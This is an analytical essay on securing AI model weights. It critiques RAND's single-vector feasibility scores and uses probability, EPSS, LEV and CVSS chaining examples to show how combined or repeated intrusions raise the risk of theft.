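# Why rating attack vectors one at a time understates the risk of combined intrusions

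## What a feasibility score for one attack vector measures

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They capture most of the value of the computing time, data and algorithmic improvements that the developer paid for. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation in the United States, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compares these with an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) to run a trained model. Besides the computing power to run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Protecting weights has therefore become a subject in its own right,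 especially for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

An attack vector is one distinct way of advancing towards a target. One example is social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up access or information. Another is using passwords or keys that someone has left exposed. A route is a set of vectors that together take an attacker from outside to the target. Along the way, the attacker may gain a foothold, which is reusable access such as an account, a machine or a key.

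Security guidance for model weights rates attack vectors one at a time, but intruders combine them. A combination's chance of success can be well above the separate ratings, or sometimes below them. The size of the gap depends partly on what the ratings measure.

### RAND's vectors, attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 attack vectors and sorts them into nine categories. Four belong to ordinary digital security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing the main security system. The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, unusual ways of reaching data or networks (such as wiretaps), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

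The list includes a vector if the researchers found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Security specialists call the full set of an attacker's actions the kill chain. The 38 vectors are the actions in that chain that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights or get the weights out.

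Nevo and colleagues then divided attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
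| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

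Each class includes the capacities of all those below it. OC3 is the most mixed, as it contains both insiders and syndicates. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. The researchers put the two together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, one at SL3 syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard state operations. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, saying only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system thwarts most top-priority operations.

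### How the experts arrived at the scores

The report gives each pairing of a vector with a class a feasibility score from 1 to 5. The scores are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government national-security personnel specialising in information security, six prominent security-industry experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two insider-threat specialists.

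The experts first gave their own estimates. Nevo and colleagues then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections over several rounds, and finally held workshops where the experts could debate in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered in ranges or in words. The published number is therefore a rough centre of opinion, which the researchers call a conceptual "center of mass", rather than a true average. The researchers also discarded claims that existing evidence directly contradicted, for example that a vector was infeasible for a class whose members had already used it several times.

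The experts largely agreed about the four digital categories but differed a good deal about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level classes. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about the vectors specific to AI.

Each score stands for a band of probability. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. Four of the 38 rows show the range:

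| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Expanding illegitimate access means turning limited access into wider access, for instance by raising an account's privileges. Candidate placement means getting one's own agent hired. The experts estimate that an amateur with a thousand dollars and a few days has about an even chance of making progress against an ordinary company through social engineering, and at most a one-in-five chance through candidate placement.

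The bands are wide, and the lowest is the hardest to interpret. Nevo and colleagues call a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", but such a vector could still succeed almost one time in five, and chances of that size add up when an attacker has many vectors to try. The scores also describe feasibility in 2024, and the researchers said the nature of social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors could change very rapidly.

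### The definitions behind a score

Box 5.1 of the report defines what the probability refers to, and the researchers gave the experts the same definitions. Several of these definitions matter when combining scores.

The score is the probability that a single operation succeeds. Nevo and colleagues point out that when a class of attackers makes many attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is higher than the score. They estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

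The victim is an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, which corresponds to SL1. If a vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume that the company has it. The scores are therefore not direct estimates of how likely the same vectors are to succeed against a developer at SL3 or SL4. Many would presumably be less likely to succeed, but the table cannot show which ones or by how much.

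Box 5.1 describes the attacker as the member of the class most capable of using the vector. A note under the table instead describes "a single arbitrary actor" from the class, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Box 5.1 is more detailed, and it is the description the experts received. If its description applies, two scores in the same column may belong to different attackers. Within OC3, the person most likely to misuse physical access might be a disgruntled employee, while the attacker most likely to exploit an unknown software flaw would be a criminal group. A single OC3 operation may not have both strengths, so combining the two scores may overstate what any one attacker can do.

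An attack vector counts as successful if it directly contributes to the theft of the weights, even if other vectors are needed to complete the theft. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a software flaw that lets an attacker run code on a random company device. This counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and as a failure if the device has no useful permissions. A score of 5 for social engineering therefore rates how feasible it is to make progress toward the weights. The chance of theft could be far lower if every later step is hard, or nearly as high if the later steps are easy from the attacker's new position.

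The probability also requires three conditions to hold together: the weakness exists in the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, probably more because states are unwilling to use it than because they lack the capacity. The researchers' second condition, ability, includes being able to carry out any other attacks that must come first. This determines what kind of probability the score is, but explaining why requires a few terms.

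### Stand-alone, conditional and inclusive likelihood

A probability of 30 percent for an operation means that, of 100 comparable operations, about 30 would succeed. Two steps are independent when the success of one tells nothing about the success of the other. For independent steps the chance that both succeed is the product of their separate chances: two steps at 50 percent each give 25 percent. Steps in an intrusion are often dependent, and then the second factor has to be a conditional likelihood, the chance that a step succeeds given what the attacker has already achieved. In symbols, for steps A and B,

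P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an operation has a 50 percent chance of obtaining an employee's account by social engineering. With the account, its chance of reaching a more sensitive system is 75 percent. Without the account, the chance is 10 percent. The second step then has three different likelihoods:

- its stand-alone likelihood, for an attacker who starts with no help from any other vector, is 10 percent;
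- its conditional likelihood, once the attacker holds the account, is 75 percent;
- its inclusive likelihood, which counts every way of getting there, is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 42.5 percent.

On RAND's scale, the same vector would score 1, 4 or 3, depending on which of the three the experts had in mind. Independence would require the 75 and the 10 to be equal.

The published scores come closest to inclusive likelihoods, because Box 5.1 counts the ability to carry out prerequisite attacks. The row for expanding illegitimate access supports this reading. An attacker needs some access before expanding it. OC1 and OC2 score 2 and 3 even though their definitions exclude any prior access to the organisation, so the experts must have allowed for an earlier step. (The 5 for OC3 may partly reflect insiders, who begin with access.) The table does not show how much of a score comes from the vector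 itself and how much from its prerequisites, so anyone who multiplies scores along a route risks counting the same obstacle twice.

What the table lacks altogether is a combined likelihood: the chance that an operation reaches the weights by any available route.

### From scores to security levels

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to assign protections to security levels. Protection against a vector starts at the lowest level whose matching class of attackers scores above 1 on that vector. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, so defences against it start at SL1. Candidate placement scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against planted employees start at SL4. Across all 38 vectors, defences start at SL1 for ten, SL2 for five, SL3 for fourteen, SL4 for eight and SL5 for one, military takeover.

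The rule depends only on whether the score exceeds 1. Vectors scored 2 and 5 both require some protection at the matching level, while a vector scored 1 requires none, even if its true chance is 19 percent. This cut-off is reasonable for a defender who must set priorities, provided that the vectors below it stay few or unconnected. Nine vectors fall below it for OC3, 23 for OC2 and 28 for OC1.

There is a good case for rating vectors separately. Nevo and colleagues hold that vulnerability to one vector is usually enough to compromise an organisation's security, and that strength against one category of attack does not protect against the others. A list of separate vectors helps a security team notice any it has overlooked. Rating them separately also spares experts from having to estimate the likelihood of theft by any means, which they can hardly do.

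The researchers acknowledge that assessing vectors in isolation does not capture the other parts of the kill chain or the ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". They give further reasons to suspect that the assessments are too low: some vectors remain unknown, most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, and a state that has already built a capability can reuse it many times at little extra cost.

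RAND's researchers reply that the security levels account for combined attacks indirectly. The above-1 rule was only one input to the levels. The researchers also considered how protections interact and the need for defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that the whole doesn't fail if one layer does. They revised each level in repeated consultation with the experts, who could draw on their knowledge of real, multi-step operations.

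This is a fair defence of the levels but a weaker one of the table. An expert who has seen intruders move from a stolen password to a server can recommend sound measures against that movement without a figure to support them. But the researchers published no estimate of how much combining attack vectors raises the risk, and they say they drafted the levels by engaging generally with expert feedback, without a strict formula. Readers therefore cannot check whether the levels allow enough for combined attacks. Anyone who uses only the scores, as could easily happen in a risk model, gets no allowance for them.

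### Chains of vectors in later guidance

Two years later, in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which leak more easily than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. They list 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier report, and keep its five classes of attacker. They are more explicit about how vectors combine, describing them as "individual techniques, not complete operations" and noting that a real campaign typically chains several from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. Treating an attack as a single sequence of steps therefore leaves out an intruder who works on the staff and the software at once.

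Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also observe that visual and audio surveillance is only one step in a much more complicated operation when the target is model weights, but becomes a high-priority threat when the target is an idea that fits into a short conversation. How useful a vector is to an attacker therefore depends on what else the attack requires. Their scores are not interchangeable with those of 2024, however. Twenty experts rated feasibility as yes or no, and the researchers pooled the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore reflect disagreement among the experts, whereas on the 2024 scale it would indicate a middling chance.

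Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that target the company specifically, for example through novel attack chains. The company's reason was that further testing should confirm that a model under this standard would add little to the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, replaced that text when it took effect in February 2026, and version 3.3 followed on 26 May 2026.

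## How many unlikely routes and repeated attempts add up

An attacker often needs only one of several vectors to work. To get a foothold in a company, for example, they might deceive an employee, find an exposed password or bribe a supplier. The chance that at least one of these succeeds can be much higher than the chance that the most promising one does.

### The chance of at least one success

The simplest way to calculate this chance is to start from the chance that everything fails. Suppose that bribery has a 20 percent chance of success, deception has a 10 percent chance, and the two are independent. Bribery fails 80 percent of the time, and deception fails in 90 percent of those cases, so both fail 72 percent of the time. At least one succeeds in the remaining 28 percent. For n independent vectors with chances p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives

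P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The answer of 28 percent is less than the sum of 30 percent because the sum double-counts the 2 percent of cases in which both vectors succeed.

If the vectors are not independent, the true chance may be higher or lower than the formula gives, but it always stays within two limits:

largest p ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ sum of the p's, or 1 if the sum is greater.

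The lower limit holds because whenever the most promising vector succeeds, at least one vector has succeeded. The upper limit holds because the sum counts every successful case at least once. The true chance equals the lower limit when the other vectors succeed only in cases where the most promising one does. It equals the sum when no two vectors succeed in the same case, as could happen if one worked only against companies that own their data centres and another only against companies that rent them.

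### Nine vectors with a score of 1

In RAND's table, nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. Four involve physical force or access: evading physical access controls, defeating the physical security of hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. The others are candidate placement, pressure on the organisation as a whole, deliberate backdoors in the access control system, model extraction, and side-channel attacks, which exploit signals that equipment leaks. Nevo and colleagues count eight in their text, perhaps because military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and rises to 2 only for OC5.

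A score of 1 covers any chance up to 20 percent. If all nine vectors had the same chance, an OC3 operation that tried them all would make progress with at least one of them this often:

| Chance of each vector | All succeed or fail together | All independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 17% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 37% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 87% | 100% |

If nine attack vectors are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of success, together they give the attacker a better than even chance of progress. An analyst who judges each vector infeasible therefore cannot conclude that the whole group is infeasible.

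These nine vectors matter little while easier ones remain open. An OC3 attacker with an 85 percent chance of success through social engineering would gain only nine percentage points from nine further independent vectors at 10 percent each. The nine matter more at SL3, where RAND's above-1 rule calls for defences against the other 29 vectors but none specifically against these. As those defences improve, the nine account for a larger share of the remaining risk. Some of the defences would presumably also work against the nine, since a programme that watches for disloyal employees may also catch a planted one.

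The 61 percent figure is also probably too high for a real operation. The band for a score of 1 includes chances of practically zero, and a criminal syndicate's chance of a military takeover must be close to zero. If five of the nine vectors had no real chance of success and the other four had a 10 percent chance each, the combined chance would be 34 percent.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can fully fund every attempt. An OC3 operation has up to $1 million, which it would have to divide among the nine vectors. Suppose spending the whole budget on one vector gave a 10 percent chance of success. If the chance fell in proportion to the money, splitting the budget equally would give about 1.1 percent for each vector and 9.6 percent overall, slightly worse than concentrating on one. If each vector kept a 5 percent chance on a ninth of the budget, the total would be 37 percent. Splitting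 the budget therefore works better when a low-budget attempt keeps most of the chance of success that full funding would give. That may be true of applying for a job under false pretences, but probably not of an armed break-in.

Finally, an attacker who makes progress towards the weights must still complete the later steps to steal them. If those steps had a 10 percent chance of success from whatever position the attacker gained, a 61 percent chance of progress would become about a 6 percent chance of theft. The combined figure is the chance of theft only if every vector in the group leads all the way to the weights.

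### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try the same vector many times. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p, the formula for n attempts becomes

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

RAND estimates more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each top cyber-capable nation. If 100 independent operations each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent. The volume is plausible, since RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Repetition matters less for OC5, because even the most advanced states mount top-priority operations infrequently.

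However, states spread their operations over many targets, so the 63 percent is the chance that an operation succeeds against at least one of them. A policymaker worried about theft from any of several AI developers may want that figure. A single developer needs to know the chance that repeated attempts on its own systems succeed, which the formula can badly misestimate.

Repeated attempts on one target are not independent, because their success depends on the same target's vulnerability. Suppose that a vector succeeds in 30 percent of operations against average companies, which gives it a score of 2. This could mean that each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success against any company, or that every attempt succeeds against 30 percent of companies and none succeeds against the rest. A single attempt on a randomly chosen company has the same chance of success in both cases, but ten attempts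 on one company would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time in the first case and only 30 percent of the time in the second.

Most cases probably fall in between. If 60 percent of companies have a certain weakness and each attempt finds it half the time when it is there, the first attempt again has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure, the chance that the target has the weakness drops from 60 to 43 percent, so the second attempt has about a 21 percent chance. Further attempts bring the total chance of success close to 60 percent but never above it, because the other 40 percent of companies don't have the weakness.

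RAND's scores give only the average chance for a single operation, so they do not distinguish between these cases. Attempts on the same target are more like separate trials when they are further apart in time, since a company that attackers could not get into last year may have new staff and software this year. Attackers and defenders may also learn from a failed attempt, which changes the chances again.

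### How vulnerability managers combine scores

Security teams already combine probabilities in this way when they decide which software flaws to fix. Many use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, built the original version from 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers had exploited 921 of them, or 3.7 percent, within a year of publication. The original statistical model estimated the chance of exploitation within the same period from 16 variables, such as the software's maker and whether anyone had published exploit code. Current scores cover the next 30 days and change daily.

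The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which publishes EPSS, recommends the at-least-one formula for combining the scores of all the flaws on a server, a network or a whole organisation. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* gives the example of an organisation with 100 flaws, each with a 5 percent chance of exploitation:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4 percent.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), its scores can be combined because they are probabilities. Scores from the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which ranks flaws by severity, cannot. RAND's feasibility scores stand for bands of probability, so they can be combined at least roughly. Teams that follow the guide *Grouped EPSS* use the combined figure to find their riskiest machines and to choose the fixes that would lower that figure most.

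FIRST's calculation assumes that flaws are exploited independently of one another. Without that assumption, if each of 100 flaws has a 5 percent chance of being exploited, the chance that at least one is exploited could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent. Real exploitation may be far from independent, for example if a criminal group adds a batch of flaws to its tools at once.

The EPSS scores behind the 99.4 percent concern exploitation anywhere that the contributing security companies can observe, and FIRST notes that its exploit data do not track whether the attempts succeed. The combined figure therefore cannot be the chance of a breach at a particular organisation. Two organisations with the same 100 flaws would get the same figure, even if one had strong defences around the affected machines and the other had none. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has criticised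 the basic description of an EPSS score as the probability that a flaw "will be exploited in the wild", calling it oversimplified to the point of being misleading and wrong.

### NIST's metric for past exploitation

Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combine scores for one flaw across time. Their metric, LEV, estimates the chance that someone has already observed attackers exploiting the flaw. It divides the flaw's history into windows of 30 days and takes the EPSS score from the first day of each:

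LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁ × EPSS₁) × (1 − w₂ × EPSS₂) × … × (1 − wₜ × EPSSₜ).

The weight w is the length of the window divided by 30 days, so it is 1 for every window except possibly the last. A variant called LEV2 uses a factor for every day, with that day's score divided by 30. It responds faster to changing scores but takes about 30 times as long to compute.

One of their examples is a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for the website software WordPress. Over 20 windows, its EPSS score never exceeded 0.16 and was often about 0.05, yet its LEV reached 0.70. A team that looked only at each month's score would have judged exploitation fairly unlikely every time.

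Mell and Spring's derivation starts with the chance of no observed exploitation in 20 windows, which equals the chance of none in the first 19 multiplied by the chance of none in the twentieth given none before it. They break down the first 19 windows in the same way until only single windows remain. This breakdown is exact and does not assume that the windows are independent. They then replace each conditional chance of no exploitation with 1 minus the EPSS score. They consider this reasonable because EPSS does not use past exploitation as an input, and its maintainers advise using it where no evidence of exploitation exists.

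Mell and Spring use a ≥ sign to mark the result as a lower bound because, they argue, attackers who have exploited a flaw once are more likely to do so again, and EPSS scores leave this out. But each factor in the product applies only if no one has observed exploitation so far, so the higher chance after exploitation does not belong in it.

LEV could also overstate the risk. If every flaw in a group has an EPSS score of 5 percent, and attackers exploit the same 5 percent of the group every month, the scores are right on average. But after 20 months, LEV would be 64 percent for every flaw, although attackers would have exploited only 5 percent of them. As with repeated attempts on one company, the months may not be independent. Mell and Spring warn that their equation could amplify small errors if its assumption of independence is wrong, and that EPSS scores could all be too high. They also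 say that the metric's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it thoroughly are not public.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Mell and Spring found that at least 40 percent of the flaws on this list had a LEV of 10 percent or less, so a cut-off at 10 percent would miss them. They argue that low-probability flaws are so numerous that attackers will exploit many of them anyway. The same pattern would appear if the scores for those flaws were too low, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

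### Why people underestimate the total

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered an explanation for this kind of mistake in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a number at hand and adjusting it, usually by too little. When people judge the chance that at least one of many events will happen, they start from the chance of a single event. If that is low, their estimate of the combined chance stays too low.

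Their evidence came from an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, in which people chose which of two events to bet on. The events involved drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble going back before the next draw:

| Event | Red marbles in the bag | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red on a single draw | 50% | 50% |
| Red on all of seven draws | 90% | 48% |
| Red at least once in seven draws | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred the single draw to the chance of at least one red in seven draws, although the single draw was less likely to win. They also preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, again choosing the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman applied the finding to complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any one of many essential parts fails, even when each part is very reliable.

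The experiment shows the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size, because the chances it compared were so close together. Bar-Hillel's participants were also not security experts judging attacks. Still, if experts reason the same way, asking them for the chance of theft by any route would not fix the problem, because they would probably start from the chance of one familiar route and adjust too little. The preference for seven reds in a row points to the opposite error within a single route. When an attacker must complete many steps that are each likely to succeed, people tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will.

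## How one completed step changes the odds and cost of the next

Most routes to model weights require several steps to all succeed. An attacker might have to obtain an employee's password, use it to enter the company's network, reach the machines that hold the weights, and copy out a very large amount of data before anyone intervenes. Each extra step is another chance to fail, so multi-step attacks seem less worrying than the separate ratings suggest.

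### Why long chains seem to favour the defender

Steps A and B cannot both succeed more often than B succeeds. For the same reason, a chain of any length is never more likely to succeed than its least likely step, and it is often much less likely. Suppose that an intrusion takes 32 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and that the steps are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is

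0.95³² = 0.19, or 19 percent.

An analyst who rated the 32 steps one at a time would find each nearly certain to succeed and might conclude that the whole attack was too. The separate ratings would then overstate the risk.

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the military idea of a kill chain into a strategy for defending computer networks. US military doctrine divides an attack on a target into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Their version has seven phases: research on the target, preparation of a malicious file, delivery, exploitation of a flaw, installation of lasting access, remote control, and finally theft or damage. The attacker has to get through every phase, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking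 any one of them.

The claim that breaking one link stops an attack is compatible with RAND's view that vulnerability to one vector is usually enough to compromise an organisation, because a link is a phase of the attack, not a vector. Every intrusion of this kind needs a delivery phase, but the attacker can use different vectors for it. A company that filters out malicious emails has closed one vector, and the attacker may still have others. Breaking a link therefore stops an attack only if the attacker can neither replace that link nor try again.

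The figure of 19 percent also depends on what the 95 percent refers to. For three steps, the general rule is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and longer chains follow the same pattern. The rule is exact and does not require independence. If each of the 32 steps has a 95 percent chance of success once all the earlier ones have succeeded, the answer is 19 percent, however closely the steps depend on one another. But if 95 percent is the chance for an attacker who starts each step with no help, it is the wrong number to multiply. Should earlier successes raise every later step to 99 percent, the whole chain would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

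Multiplying the likelihoods of the steps is correct, but each one should be estimated on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded. The more each step helps with the next, the larger the error from using stand-alone likelihoods instead.

### What an earlier step can supply

Some steps are impossible until the attacker meets a certain condition. In 2024, attackers exploited two flaws in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. According to the company's advisory *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS*, one flaw works only for someone who is already an administrator of the firewall. The other gives administrator privileges to an outsider, according to the advisory *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*. An outsider who gains those privileges can then exploit the flaw that requires them.

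An earlier step can also give the attacker an identity to use in the next one. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 of the severity scale CVSS describes a flaw that reveals the password of root, the most powerful account on a computer, to someone with an ordinary account on the same machine. That person can then log back in as root and use ordinary commands to do things that would otherwise have required another flaw. Even an identity with few privileges may be enough to steal data. RAND cites a 2022 case in which the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft through what the company called limited access.

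Information is less immediately useful to an attacker than an identity, but it may become just as valuable. In a companion example from FIRST, a flaw in a web server reveals the root password to a stranger on the internet. Nobody knows whether the stranger has anywhere to log in, so FIRST tells analysts to count only the loss of the password. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the flaw that lets an ordinary user become root. By design, the 7.5 excludes the possibility that another step later gives the stranger a place to log in, where the same password gives them full control of the machine.

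Taking over a trusted machine can give an attacker access to systems that accept connections only from certain places. Palo Alto Networks advises its customers to let only trusted internal addresses reach a firewall's management page. For customers who allow access from a single approved machine, the company lowers the severity of the flaw that an outsider can exploit from 9.3 to 5.9, because an attacker would first need privileged access to that machine. The lower score is fair for an attacker who is still outside, but too low for one who has already taken over the approved machine.

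An earlier step can also make a later one cheaper. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 price for a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser, which is half of the largest OC3 budget and 50 times the largest OC2 budget. An operation that already had such a tool, perhaps from previous work, could spend the money on something else. Cost affects likelihood too, because RAND's definition of success requires the attacker to be willing to go ahead. If a step would cost $1.2 million from outside and $300,000 from inside, a syndicate with $1 million can't complete the step until it gets inside.

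Completing one step can also make the next less likely. A noisy break-in may alert the security team, which lowers the conditional likelihood of the next step below its stand-alone likelihood. An attacker may also spend so much on the first step that too little money or time remains for the second.

### An example with two steps

Suppose that step A, taking over an employee's account, succeeds 50 percent of the time. Step B, reaching the servers that hold the weights, has a stand-alone likelihood of 10 percent, but it succeeds 60 percent of the time after A. (These figures are invented.) The chance that both steps succeed is

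0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 percent.

Someone who multiplied the stand-alone likelihoods would get 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. The true chance is six times as high.

Out of 100 operations of this kind, 50 would complete A, and 30 of those would go on to complete B. Of the 50 that failed at A, 5 would still complete B. B would therefore succeed in 35 of the 100, an inclusive likelihood of 35 percent.

A chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, as measured by how often that step succeeds across all operations. B succeeds in 35 percent of all operations, so the chain's 30 percent success rate is consistent with this rule. B's stand-alone likelihood of 10 percent applies only to an unaided attacker and does not limit the chain. A low stand-alone rating for one step therefore does not show that a route containing that step is unlikely to work.

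The gap grows with the length of the chain. If a step C also has a stand-alone likelihood of 10 percent but a 60 percent chance after the first two steps, the stand-alone figures give 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, while the true chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18 percent. The error grows from a factor of 6 with two steps to a factor of 36 with three.

Dependence also gives the defender more reason to stop A. Blocking A cuts the chance that an attacker completes B from 35 percent to 10, although by the stand-alone figures it removes a risk of only 5 percent. This supports the advice of Hutchins and colleagues to break the chain, but 10 percent of the attacks still get through because B is possible without A.

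### Whether RAND's scores leave this out

Whether RAND's scores miss the help that one step gives another depends on how the experts understood the question. In the example, they could have rated B in three ways:

| Likelihood the experts had in mind | Rating of B | RAND score | Rating multiplied by A's 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 10% | 1 | 5% |
| Inclusive | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Conditional on A | 60% | 3 or 4 | 30% |

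The definitions in Box 5.1 support the inclusive reading because they count prerequisite attacks. An expert who followed them fully would give B a score of 2, while one who pictured an attacker who had completed no earlier steps would give it a 1. Under RAND's above-1 rule, only the score of 2 would call for a specific defence against B at the matching security level.

Single-vector scores therefore understate the risk if the experts judged each vector as if the attacker had completed no earlier steps, or if they overlooked some of the routes that lead to it. If they counted all the earlier steps, B's score already includes the help from A. Multiplying A's 50 percent by B's 35 percent would then count the difficulty of A twice and give 17.5 percent, which is still too low, though by a factor of 1.7 instead of 6. If the rating for a route's last step accounts for every way of reaching it,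 an analyst doesn't need to multiply, because the rating is already the chance of completing that step by any route.

The scores for expanding illegitimate access suggest that the experts counted at least the most obvious prerequisites. But A in the example is not strictly a prerequisite, because B sometimes succeeds without it, so an expert could follow the wording of Box 5.1 exactly and leave A out.

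Overlooked routes are another likely source of error. Suppose that bribing a contractor, which succeeds 30 percent of the time independently of A, would also raise B's chance to 60 percent, and that doing both would raise it no further. At least one of the two then succeeds 65 percent of the time, and B's inclusive likelihood is

0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.425, or 42.5 percent.

An expert who thought of both routes would give B a score of 3. One who forgot the contractor would give it a 2, and one who also forgot the employee's account would give it a 1. Most of RAND's experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so the person who knew most about B may have known little about bribery. The workshops probably helped by bringing together people with different knowledge. But without a record of which earlier steps each expert considered, readers cannot tell how much too low the scores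 are.

### Chained flaws in vulnerability scoring

The same problem is easier to examine in CVSS, a system for scoring software flaws, because FIRST publishes its rules. A CVSS base score rates one flaw at a time, combining how easily an attacker can exploit it with how much damage that would do.

Attackers often exploit several flaws together, and FIRST calls scoring them as a combination vulnerability chaining. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the advice of the 2019 guide almost unchanged. When one flaw is exploitable only after another, analysts may score the pair as a unit, using the least restrictive conditions for exploitation and the most serious impact. They should also list each flaw with its own score alongside the chained score. Both editions describe chaining as guidance for analysts and "not a formal metric", so software makers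 need not publish a chained score.

FIRST illustrates the method with two flaws. A local flaw lets an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine do serious damage. A remote flaw lets an outsider run code on the machine if a user there takes some action, but the damage is minor. Exploiting the remote flaw gives the outsider the access that the local flaw requires. FIRST does not print the scores, but the version 3.1 formula gives 6.3 for the remote flaw, 7.8 for the local flaw and 8.8 for the chain. The chain scores higher than either flaw because it is as easy to start as the remote one and does as much damage as the local one.

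This method corrects the understatement but may overcorrect. It combines the ease of the first step with the damage of the last, so it treats the last step as certain once the first has succeeded. If the local flaw were much harder to exploit, its own score would fall from 7.8 to 7.0, but the chain would still score 8.8. Setting the conditional likelihood of the second step to 100 percent is reasonable for a worst case but too high for an estimate.

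The two firewall flaws of 2024 show what separate scores can hide in practice. CVE numbers are the standard labels for publicly known flaws.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0012 | Network access to the management page | Administrator privileges | 9.3, critical |
| CVE-2024-9474 | Administrator privileges | Root privileges, the highest on the device | 6.9, medium |

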